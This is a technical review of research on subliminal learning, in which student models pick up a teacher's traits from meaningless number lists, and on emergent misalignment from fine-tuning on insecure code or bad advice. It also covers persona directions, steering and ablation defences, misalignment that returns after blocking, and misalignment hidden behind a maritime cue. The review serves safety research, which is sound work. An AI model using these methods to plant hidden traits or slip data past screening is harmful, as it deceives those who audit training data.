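Bad medical advice is obviously connected to bad character, so a reader could guess why training on it might push a model along a persona direction. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that have no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. The "student" starts as a copy of the same model, without the cat prompt, and trains on about 10,000 of these lists. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student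 often says "cat".

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named cats 2% of the time before this training and 68% afterwards, averaged over six runs. They argue that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns the same vector because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers. They call this process steering vector distillation, since distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

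### Two vectors and four tests

Let $h(s,x)$ be the original model's residual stream for system prompt *s* and number prompt *x*, and let $h'(s,x)$ be the student's. Blank and colleagues define

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(\text{neutral},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\big].$$

The teacher vector is the average effect of the cat prompt, and the student vector is the average effect of fine-tuning. By default, both come from the token position where the assistant's turn begins. To follow the student during training, the researchers calculate the average shift $\Delta h_n$ after *n* steps and compare it with the teacher vector:

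$$\mathrm{EAS}_n = \cos\big(v_{\text{teacher}},\,\Delta h_n\big).$$

The researchers averaged this "empirical activation similarity" over all layers. It rose steadily during the first 1,000 steps, but stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. The teacher vectors for different traits partly resemble each other because they all come from number prompts. When the researchers subtracted this common part, each student vector still matched its own teacher vector and was usually almost perpendicular to the others. The measure compares averages, so it cannot show whether the student's shift is constant across prompts.

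They then tested whether the vectors cause the preference, by adding and removing each one.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Add it to the original model | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Student | Restore the original model's component along it in the student | Over 50% of the trait disappears |
| Teacher | Add it to the original model instead of using the cat prompt, and train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the trait |
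| Teacher | Remove it from the prompted teacher, and train a student on the numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |

If *u* is the student vector scaled to length one, the restoration replaces the student's activation $h'$ with

$$h' + \big[(h-h')\cdot u\big]\,u.$$

This undoes the change that fine-tuning made along *u* and leaves everything else unchanged. It is a cleaner test of whether *u* is necessary than setting the component to zero, which can push activations to values the model never normally produces.

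The sufficiency tests are less clean, because the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. In Qwen, they took the student vector from layer 10 and added 0.6 times that vector at every layer. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total shift may be larger than the one fine-tuning produced. Even so, adding the vector did not reproduce the student's full preference for cats, so Blank and colleagues claim that the vector is the main cause but not the only one. They got similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases instead of numbers, and when they gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning it on 400 questions and answers. In the fine-tuning case, the student named cats only 19% of the time. Adding its vector to the original model produced 58% of this preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

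### Which preferences carry over?

If the student learns a vector, it should acquire only those preferences that the vector can produce. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen with the teacher vectors for 16 animals and separately trained a student for each. The steering and training results correlated at 0.752. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and neither did training. Steering worked well for peacocks, and although the student had not acquired that preference after two passes through the data, it had after ten.

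Two later studies weaken this result. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used the same Qwen model with a rank-one LoRA and a higher learning rate, and preferences for frogs and rabbits transferred strongly. So the earlier failures were due at least partly to the training settings. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made 102 teachers with a preference for dogs from Pythia-160M, a small open model. Transfer correlated at 0.80 with how well a teacher's vector steered the original model, and at 0.86 with the strength of the teacher's own preference. After accounting for the strength of that preference, steering explained only another 0.3 percentage points of the variation in transfer. They compared teachers with the same preference, whereas Blank and colleagues compared animals, so the two studies'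 correlations measure different things. But a strong preference in the teacher could account for both good steering and good transfer.

### Why the numbers push along the vector

Blank and colleagues offer measurements of the gradient instead of a formal derivation, but a short calculation shows why the effect should occur. Suppose the original model with a vector *v* added writes the number lists, and the student is the same model with a vector *u* added, starting from $u=0$. Write $p_v$ and $p_u$ for the probabilities that the two give to each list. The student's expected loss is then

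$$L(u) = H(p_v) + \mathrm{KL}(p_v\,\|\,p_u).$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher's lists, which the student cannot change. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when $u=v$. For small vectors it is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(v-u)^\top F\,(v-u),$$

where the matrix *F* describes how strongly small changes in the activations affect the probabilities of the numbers. Gradient descent moves *u* in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which at the start is $Fv$. The component of this push along *v* has the same sign as $v^\top Fv$. That quantity is never negative, and it is positive whenever *v* changes the probabilities of the numbers at all, to this order of approximation. The calculation nowhere requires *v* to have a meaning.

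The push may still point mostly in directions other than $v$. Suppose $v=(0.1,\,1)$ and the numbers are 100 times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, so that $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Then $Fv=(10,\,1)$, which has a cosine of only 0.20 with $v$. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and each batch of lists adds noise, so the cosine can be much smaller. But the noise changes from batch to batch while the push towards $v$ persists, so the push can add up over many steps.

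Blank and colleagues looked for this signal in the original model. They calculated the average gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream on 1,024 prompts with the cat teacher's numbers, and again with numbers from a neutral teacher. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect that training on any numbers would have. The remaining push had a small positive component along the teacher vector. The vector also helped the original model predict the cat teacher's numbers. Adding half of it at a single token position lowered the loss on those lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the full cat prompt.

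Training changes weights, however, and a weight change that helps with numbers must also affect questions about animals. Suppose a layer receives input *x*, and the loss has gradient *g* with respect to its output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* then changes the layer's output for another input $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,(x\cdot x')\,g.$$

The effect carries over fully where the two inputs are the same, as they are at the start of the prompt. Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker, comes before both the number lists and the animal questions. Its tokens have the same activations in both cases because later tokens don't affect them.

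Nief and colleagues recovered most of the preference by switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little by switching it on everywhere else. Students trained with the default system prompt named cats 39% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 2.6% of the time with an empty one. In this setting, the learned vector acts partly like a new definition of "Qwen", much as Wang, Engels and colleagues' vectors did for their codenames.

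A weak but persistent gradient can also transfer abilities in much smaller networks. In a toy version of subliminal learning, a teacher network that classifies handwritten digits has a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match those extra outputs learns to classify digits too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) compares the gradient from this training with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The average cosine between the two was only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps, and the students reached 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports 75% accuracy when teacher and student start from the same weights and 9.5% when they do not.

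A constant vector does not explain the toy case. When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of such a network, which amounts to adding a fixed vector at each layer, the student's performance stayed close to chance. Imitating a teacher with the same starting weights can therefore transfer a trait without a steering vector. The evidence that a vector accounts for much of the transfer in language models comes only from separate tests on those models.

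### Adam and the outliers

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average $m_i$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $s_i$, of its square, and makes the step

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{s_i}+\epsilon},$$

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with a consistently large gradient therefore moves no further than one with a consistently small gradient. In the two-coordinate example, SGD moves along $(10,\,1)$, whereas dividing each coordinate by its own size gives $(1,\,1)$. This raises the cosine with *v* from 0.20 to 0.77.

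In Blank and colleagues' experiments, Adam installed the preference for cats and SGD did not, even with learning rates adjusted so that both reached similar losses. They traced SGD's failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominated the updates and obscured the signal along the teacher vector. To test this, they froze the 10% of parameters to which Adam had given the smallest scales, which had the largest gradients. When they trained the rest at one common scale, subliminal learning returned. This suggests that Adam helps mainly by limiting the updates to these outliers, although the researchers have no principled explanation of why scaling each parameter separately should be necessary.

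Other groups have since shown that Adam isn't strictly necessary. Nief and colleagues found SGD about as effective as Adam on Qwen, but Blank and colleagues failed to replicate this. Tang and colleagues got SGD to work on Pythia with a learning rate several hundred times larger than Adam's. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam. SGD then transferred the preference from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Adam succeeded even with the repeated lists. The outliers may explain why SGD needs so much more tuning or data, but SGD can still learn the vector.

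### Random vectors are learned too

The gradient calculation predicts that a student will learn any vector that affects the teacher's numbers, whether or not it represents a concept. Blank and colleagues tested this by replacing the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector. Some vectors were random, and others represented styles, such as talking like a pirate or Shakespeare. For each vector, they generated 100,000 number lists and trained a student on them. Within 1,000 steps, every student's shift had a cosine above 0.5 with its teacher's vector, even when that vector was random. The students also became better at predicting the steered lists.

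A vector changed the student's style only if it strongly changed the original model's style. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had little effect on the teacher's ordinary conversation, and students learned these vectors without adopting the styles. A student can also learn a random vector, because the vector changes the number probabilities, but the later layers do not turn it into a recognizable trait. Whether a student that learns a vector also acquires a trait therefore depends on how the model already processes that direction.

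In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) show that a teacher's steering vector can be approximately recovered from the number lists it generates. They steered teachers in a chosen range of layers with vectors trained to make the model produce an animal's name or a sentence such as "AI is superior to humans". The students' activations shifted along the same vector, most strongly near the steered layers. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations generally shifted the student the other way. They then froze the original model and trained a single new vector to predict the number lists. This vector had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's, and when they added it to the model, its answers to neutral prompts showed the hidden bias.

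This contrasts with the vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained on out-of-context tasks, which varied with the starting point. In Morgulis and Hewitt's experiment, one particular vector had shaped the data, so there was a specific vector for training to recover. No vector produced the distances between City 50337 and Sydney, and many vectors may fit them equally well.

### Why the effect rarely crosses between models

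Adding a cat vector makes a model write about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Any model that can write about cats has some direction that makes it do so, but how that direction affects numbers depends on incidental details of the model's weights. Fine-tuning on numbers that Qwen wrote with its cat vector added can therefore install the cat direction only in a model that shares those details.

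Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own trait vectors made its number lists easier to predict, but that adding OLMo-3-7B's vectors made Qwen's lists harder to predict. When they trained Qwen students on OLMo's numbers and OLMo students on Qwen's, none of the three animal preferences they tried transferred convincingly. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for cats also did not transfer to four other sizes of Qwen2.5, where the change ranged from −3.7 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with 65.7 when teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a related explanation without a steering vector. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns biases into shifts in the numbers, so a student needs the same network to turn those shifts back into biases.

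A preference can also pass weakly between different models. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million of Qwen's lists, and it went from never naming cats in 1,000 answers to naming them a few percent of the time. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named them 57% to 80% of the time. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that 97% of students with the same original model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than any control student. The figure was 19% when the two models had started from different random weights and seen their pretraining data in a different order, and the typical gain among those students was under one percentage point. The explanation from model-specific accidents predicts this large drop but doesn't account for the small effect that remains.

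### Full fine-tuning needs more data

Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in any of three models when they used full fine-tuning on a prompted teacher's numbers. When they steered the teacher directly, full fine-tuning did distil the steering vectors, but more weakly and less consistently, with cosines above 0.3 instead of 0.5. They infer that the effect exists with a prompted teacher but is too weak to notice. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Later results depend on the teacher, the optimizer and the amount of data.

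| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | SGD with LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Transfer | Transfer with SGD, none with Adam |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer with 100,000 different lists | Transfer with 500,000 lists, almost none with 25,800 |

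Feng and colleagues give the most convincing explanation of the pattern, which is that a model with many adjustable weights can fit a small dataset by memorizing individual lists. With 25,800 lists, a rank-one LoRA made the student name cats 87% of the time, and full fine-tuning only 3%. Each new list makes memorizing harder, whereas a single change that accounts for the teacher's habits fits them all. Restricting the weights has a similar effect. A rank-128 LoRA trained on 10,000 lists acquired no preference for cats, but with a penalty on large weights it named them 78% of the time. With the penalty, one direction in each weight matrix contained 87% of the update's squared size, up from 15%. Wang, Engels and colleagues also suspected overfitting when their all-layer LoRAs failed on the hidden cities.

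The fully fine-tuned students that did acquire a preference spread their weight changes over far more directions. They could still have learned a steering vector, because a nearly constant shift in activations doesn't require a low-rank update. Feng and colleagues measured the weights but not the activation shifts, so it is still unknown whether full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists installs the teacher's vector. Training methods also affect whether emergent misalignment uses a shared direction.

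### A vector without readable evidence

Someone reading the training data would have no reason to expect a preference for cats. Blank and colleagues had a language model screen the lists for hidden references, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives or the character codes that spell "cat". Students also learn a random vector, which is stronger evidence that the lists don't need hidden references, because a random vector has no meaning to refer to.

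The signal can be statistically simple even when people can't recognize it. Tang and colleagues replaced Pythia teachers' lists with independently drawn numbers, keeping only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. When they reassigned the same frequencies to different numbers of equal length, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. The student therefore responds to particular numbers being slightly too common, although a person would see no connection between those numbers and dogs. In OLMo, lists that kept the original frequencies preserved only 5% to 36% of the transfer, so more of the signal there must lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

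On the vector account, training can therefore install a concept's vector even if the content of the data doesn't suggest that concept. Adding the vector only has to make the data easier for that particular model to predict. For the belief-update account, it matters whether such numbers count as evidence for the model even though a reader can't interpret them.

Subliminal learning is also an unusually favourable case for the vector account. The teacher is the student's starting model with one prompt or vector applied to every example, so a single constant shift is almost guaranteed to explain much of the difference between the two. When a model is instead trained on insecure code from another source, there may be no single vector that predicts the examples well.

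## When does fine-tuning use the direction?

Training on insecure code can move a model along a persona direction, depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the model along the persona direction and made it broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning did neither. They explain the difference by treating the direction as a shortcut that training takes when it has too few adjustable weights to learn the task another way.

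### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

The experiments fine-tuned both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct model, which was further trained as an assistant. Each run made one pass through either Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure answers to coding requests or, as a control, 6,000 secure answers to the same requests. Some runs trained a rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer, and others updated all the weights. Each model then answered each of the usual eight questions 100 times. Drake and Eberstadt measured misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

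After LoRA training on insecure code, 3.4% of the instruct model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. In the instruct model, LoRA on insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misalignment than LoRA on secure code, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.3. Full fine-tuning showed no reliable difference between the two datasets. The contrast held with four other random seeds.

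A fully fine-tuned model often answers general questions with code, which leaves fewer prose answers that could be misaligned. To check whether this hid misalignment, the researchers told a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason step by step before answering. The share of answers in prose rose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

Among the LoRAs, a higher rank meant less misalignment. With one run per rank, the misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how closely the average shift in activations that training caused on a fixed set of prompts matched the persona direction, which they defined as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine similarity also fell with rank, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32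 and 0.05 at rank 64. For full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model had moved slightly away from the persona.

These cosines are small. Even at rank 1, the persona direction accounts for about 3% of the squared length of the average shift. The negative sign also has little to do with insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model almost as far from the direction (an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code). The two datasets differ under LoRA, where only insecure code moved the model toward the direction. Estimating the direction from the LoRA models' own misaligned answers may have favoured LoRA a little in this comparison.

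The contrast also depends on the model. LoRAs on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 produced about 2% misalignment or less at every rank, but GPT-4o became misaligned when OpenAI's researchers fully fine-tuned it on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after what it describes as full-weight training on the same kind of data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. So a developer can't assume that full fine-tuning is the safer method for a new model.

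### Bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning could also make Qwen2.5-32B misaligned. After training on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, the instruct model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The 7B model reached about 24%. One possible explanation is that bad medical advice has a stronger effect because its harm is easier to see than a security hole. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers in four datasets rated for how explicit their harm was, and compared the ratings with misalignment after full fine-tuning.

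| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4 |

Among the three kinds of advice, misalignment was lower when the harm was more explicit. Each rate is an average over one base and one instruct model, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated, but the gap between 21.7% and 6.4% is large.

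### Transplanting and ablating the direction

The cosines show that LoRA moves activations towards the persona, but not that this movement causes the misbehaviour. To test whether adding the direction is enough to cause misbehaviour, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one misaligned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Over three training seeds, 2.83% of the recipients' answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same length. They dropped a fourth seed because its source model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction. In a larger test with 2,000 answers for each direction, the persona direction produced misaligned answers 3.55% of the time and a random direction 0.90%. A sentiment direction produced them 0.38% of the time in a separate run of 800 answers. The persona direction caused misalignment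 on all eight questions.

The transplant thus produced about as much misalignment as LoRA training had, although the researchers chose the strength that worked best. It is harder to explain why the effect depends on the recipient. The researchers used two models because, they argued, a base model contains the direction but cannot express it coherently. Yet the recipient in the 3.55% result was a base model, and in a later test the base model expressed the persona while two instruction-tuned models resisted it. Assistant training alone therefore does not determine whether a model acts on the direction.

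The necessity test required a model with more misalignment to remove, so it was run on the instruct model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own persona direction in the most effective group of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the persona direction in all layers reduced misalignment to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent. Ablating the direction derived from insecure code did not reduce misalignment.

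The direction that passed the sufficiency test came from insecure code, and the one that passed the necessity test came from medical advice. These directions differ considerably. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions after whitening, a rescaling that stops the few dimensions in which activations vary most from dominating the cosine. Code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs of datasets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the code training with a new seed gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs cannot explain the low values. In its own sufficiency test, the medical direction clearly beat the controls only at the highest strength. Together, the two tests support several partly related directions better than one direction that is both sufficient and necessary.

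### A shortcut that lowers the loss

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Moving towards a persona that would write such code is an easy way to reduce the training loss, but it also brings in the persona's other habits. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill directly, without the persona. They credit Soligo and colleagues with the earlier idea that broad misalignment is the lower-loss solution, and add that this depends on the training method. Bad medical advice differs, in their account, because any good fit to it is already close to broad misalignment, so extra capacity doesn't prevent the misalignment.

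To test this, they measured how the loss *L* on the training answers changes when one pushes the activations *h* a little way along the persona direction $\hat P$:

$$g = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,L(h+\alpha\hat P)\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

A negative slope *g* means that moving towards the persona makes the answers easier to predict. In the instruct model before fine-tuning, *g* was −0.52 for insecure code, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, *g* was −0.004, as we would expect if the model had learned another way to do the task.

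However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as large, and LoRA on secure code did not move the model towards the persona at all. Most of the initial slope must therefore come from something the two datasets share, such as their format. The shortcut explanation must rely on the remaining difference of 0.15, or on some threshold between the two slopes.

The researchers then measured the slope in models fully fine-tuned on each of the four datasets. Its size was 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine. The datasets rank in the same order by misalignment rate, but four items would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. The measurement came after training, when the models were already misaligned, so it hasn't yet been used to predict anything. The slope is also harder to interpret after training, because it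 would be zero for every dataset if training had fully minimized the loss and could shift activations freely along the direction.

At 7B, the slope for insecure code before training was slightly positive (0.024), which fits the absence of misalignment in the smaller model. But the slope after medical training at 7B was only 0.013, although about 24% of that model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the direct route. Because their account allows two routes, it is compatible with a misaligned model whether the slope is large or small. An independent measure of how close a dataset is to broad misalignment would make the account easier to test, but their geometric measure barely separated medicine from code.

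There is better evidence that full fine-tuning never takes the shortcut on insecure code. If it took the shortcut early and abandoned it later, misalignment would rise and then fall during training. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any of eight checkpoints, even at step 11, when only 159 of 800 answers were code. Reducing the weight update to its largest components also revealed no hidden movement towards the persona, since the cosine stayed negative regardless of how many components were kept. With the medical update, however, misalignment returned gradually as more components were restored, so the change that causes it is spread over many dimensions of the weights.

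Another test penalized large weight changes during full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed at or below about 1%. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters, not its size. But the stronger penalties also stopped the model from writing insecure code, so these runs are weak evidence about how a model learns the task when only small weight changes are allowed.

The order in which models learn is a further difficulty. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. If the persona were a shortcut to the task, it should appear while the model is still learning the task. Misalignment that appears later looks more like a side effect of continued training, as the accumulation account holds, although the persona might still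 help reduce the small remaining loss.

### Adding, subtracting and ablating during training

If training uses a direction, controlling that direction during training should change the outcome. Researchers have controlled directions in several ways, with results that at first seem contradictory.

Chen and colleagues' preventative steering adds a persona vector during training and removes it afterwards. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training but not afterwards. They found the directions with principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

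Drake and Eberstadt ablated only their persona direction when training a rank-32 LoRA on insecure code. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. Both models wrote insecure code at similar rates, so the ablation had not simply blocked learning.

They also did the reverse of preventative steering, subtracting the persona vector while fully fine-tuning the 7B model on bad medical advice. Average misalignment over three seeds rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%, no more than ordinary training.

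A model with one dimension shows how all of these results could come from the same direction. Let *w* be the shift along the direction that the weights learn, *s* the shift that researchers add during training, and *t* the total shift that would fit the data best. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly

$$L = \frac{k}{2}\,(w+s-t)^2,$$

where *k* measures how strongly the data favour that position. Training moves *w* towards $t-s$, and *w* is what remains when the steering stops.

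| Operation during training | What the weights learn |
|---|---|
| None ($s=0$) | $w=t$ |
| Add the vector ($s=t$) | $w=0$ |
| Subtract the vector ($s=-t$) | $w=2t$ |
| Ablate the direction | *w* stays near 0, because changing it has no effect on the loss |

Subtracting the direction during fine-tuning makes the weights compensate, and the compensation remains after the subtraction ends. Ablation doesn't cause this compensation, because it sets the component along the direction to zero regardless of the weights. Nadaf makes the same distinction when discussing the rise to 50%.

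The calculation also bears on one of Drake and Eberstadt's negative results. When they added the persona vector during full fine-tuning on code at 7B, the model became no more misaligned than with a random vector. They conclude that moving along the direction cannot install the behaviour, so the behaviour must depend on the structure of the weight update. But if the steering stops before the test, as it does in preventative steering, adding the vector should make the weights learn less of the persona, so the same result would follow even if the direction were the whole cause of misalignment. The result also comes from a single run, at a model size where even LoRA on insecure code has little effect.

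They conclude that removing the direction works for insecure code and can backfire for openly harmful advice. The experiments do not support this general rule because they changed four things at once. The code experiment ablated the direction in a 32B model fine-tuned with LoRA, while the medical-advice experiment subtracted it in a 7B model with full fine-tuning. The difference between ablation and subtraction could explain the reversal even if the datasets made no difference. Nadaf successfully removed a subspace during training, apparently on bad advice, which also counts against the rule.

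The rise in misalignment under subtraction is still good evidence that the direction matters for medical training. The weights would not compensate for the subtraction unless the data favoured a particular position along the direction, and compensating along a random direction did not increase misalignment. But the ablation result suggests that the persona direction is not the only route to misalignment, because blocking it throughout training left about two-fifths of the misalignment.

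### How well does supplying the trait work?

Preventative steering usually leaves a good deal for the weights to learn, although the one-dimensional model predicts that steering at the right strength would leave nothing. In their audit of the method, Tang and colleagues trained three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three.

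In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but reduced hallucination only to 77%. Much of the drop in harmful compliance may have come from reversing an effect of the hallucination data, which had made the models more willing to comply. Each result comes from one run, but the change is too large to dismiss. Evidently, a vector extracted for one trait can replace part of the change that training would have made to another, so success with a persona vector doesn't show that the vector isolates the named trait.

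In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on nine tasks whose data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answers in French that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Preventative steering was among the best existing methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. Concept ablation did worse on average, though the confidence intervals were wide. Their own method replaces the vector with a LoRA trained beforehand on the unwanted trait. They attach this frozen LoRA while training a new one on the task, then discard the frozen one. The basic form of this method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted one.

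Attaching the frozen LoRA lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if the LoRA supplies part of the behaviour in the training data. A random LoRA of the same size did not benefit the final model. But a LoRA trained on an unrelated trait also gave some protection on several tasks, which the one-dimensional model does not predict. Riché and colleagues suggest that the language model may learn behaviour that depends on the attached LoRA, so the behaviour disappears when they detach it.

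Preventative steering may sometimes work this way too. It succeeded when the unwanted trait was writing in a letter-shifting cipher that the model did not know. The vector came from a prompt that the model could not follow, so it could hardly have supplied the ability to use the cipher. Preventing a trait is therefore weaker evidence about a causal direction than the rise in the trait when the direction is subtracted, because losing a cue would not explain that rise.

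### Blocked misalignment can return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked a set of features instead of a single direction. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features at layer 20 that had changed most. They kept 20 that worked in both directions, causing misalignment when they steered the original model and reducing it when they steered the misaligned one. They then trained the original model again, adding a penalty to its usual loss:

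$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_i-z_i^0)^2+\sum_{i\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_i^0-z_i)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature's strength in the model during training, and $z_i^0$ is its strength in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that had risen in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those that had fallen. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in its harmful direction.

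After one pass through the financial data, misalignment was 40% without the penalty and 21% with $\lambda=1{,}000$. At $\lambda=100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for health, legal, career, educational and car advice and for code with security holes. At $\lambda=13{,}000$, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced misalignment by an average of 93% over six domains, while success at the narrow task fell by only 4%. Penalizing random features did not have this effect.

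The number of blocked features also mattered. Misalignment dropped sharply once the researchers blocked about 13. Blocking only the three features added just before the drop had little effect, so the drop was not due to one crucial feature among them. This is more consistent with fine-tuning using a small subspace than a single direction.

Misalignment returned as training continued, reaching about 32% after two passes through the financial data with $\lambda=3{,}000$. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again on the training answers. They may still have been active on the test questions, which the penalty does not cover.

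Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the misbehaviour returned. It did so even when they froze the layers after layer 20, so its return doesn't depend on those layers learning to restore it. Replacing layer 20's activations with the original model's at every generated token reduced misalignment to zero, so the signal must already be present at layer 20. A new search there found other features that could steer misalignment, with about 60% of the original set's average effect. Blocking both sets together kept misalignment lower over several passes.

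This is what one would expect if the data keep pulling the model towards misalignment and the penalty only closes one route. In the one-dimensional model, adding a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ for positive *w* gives

$$w = \frac{k}{k+2\lambda}\,t.$$

With $\lambda=4.5k$, the weights learn only a tenth of the shift, but nine-tenths of the original pull remains. In a real model, that pull can act on any other direction that has a similar effect on the answers. Ablation also leaves the pull in place, whereas adding the full vector removes it by supplying the shift that fits the data. If that is why preventative steering works, its benefits should outlast those of blocking as training continues. Training with each method for several passes over the same data would test this.

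## What does a constant vector leave unexplained?

A vector added to every prompt should change a model's behaviour on most kinds of prompt. Yet some fine-tuned models behave normally until a prompt contains a particular cue, and others learn different facts about dozens of people. Explaining these results with a vector requires either showing how a constant shift could produce them or accepting that the shift varies with the input.

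### Misalignment behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only hide it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but it gave some when the questions had a maritime setting. Its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

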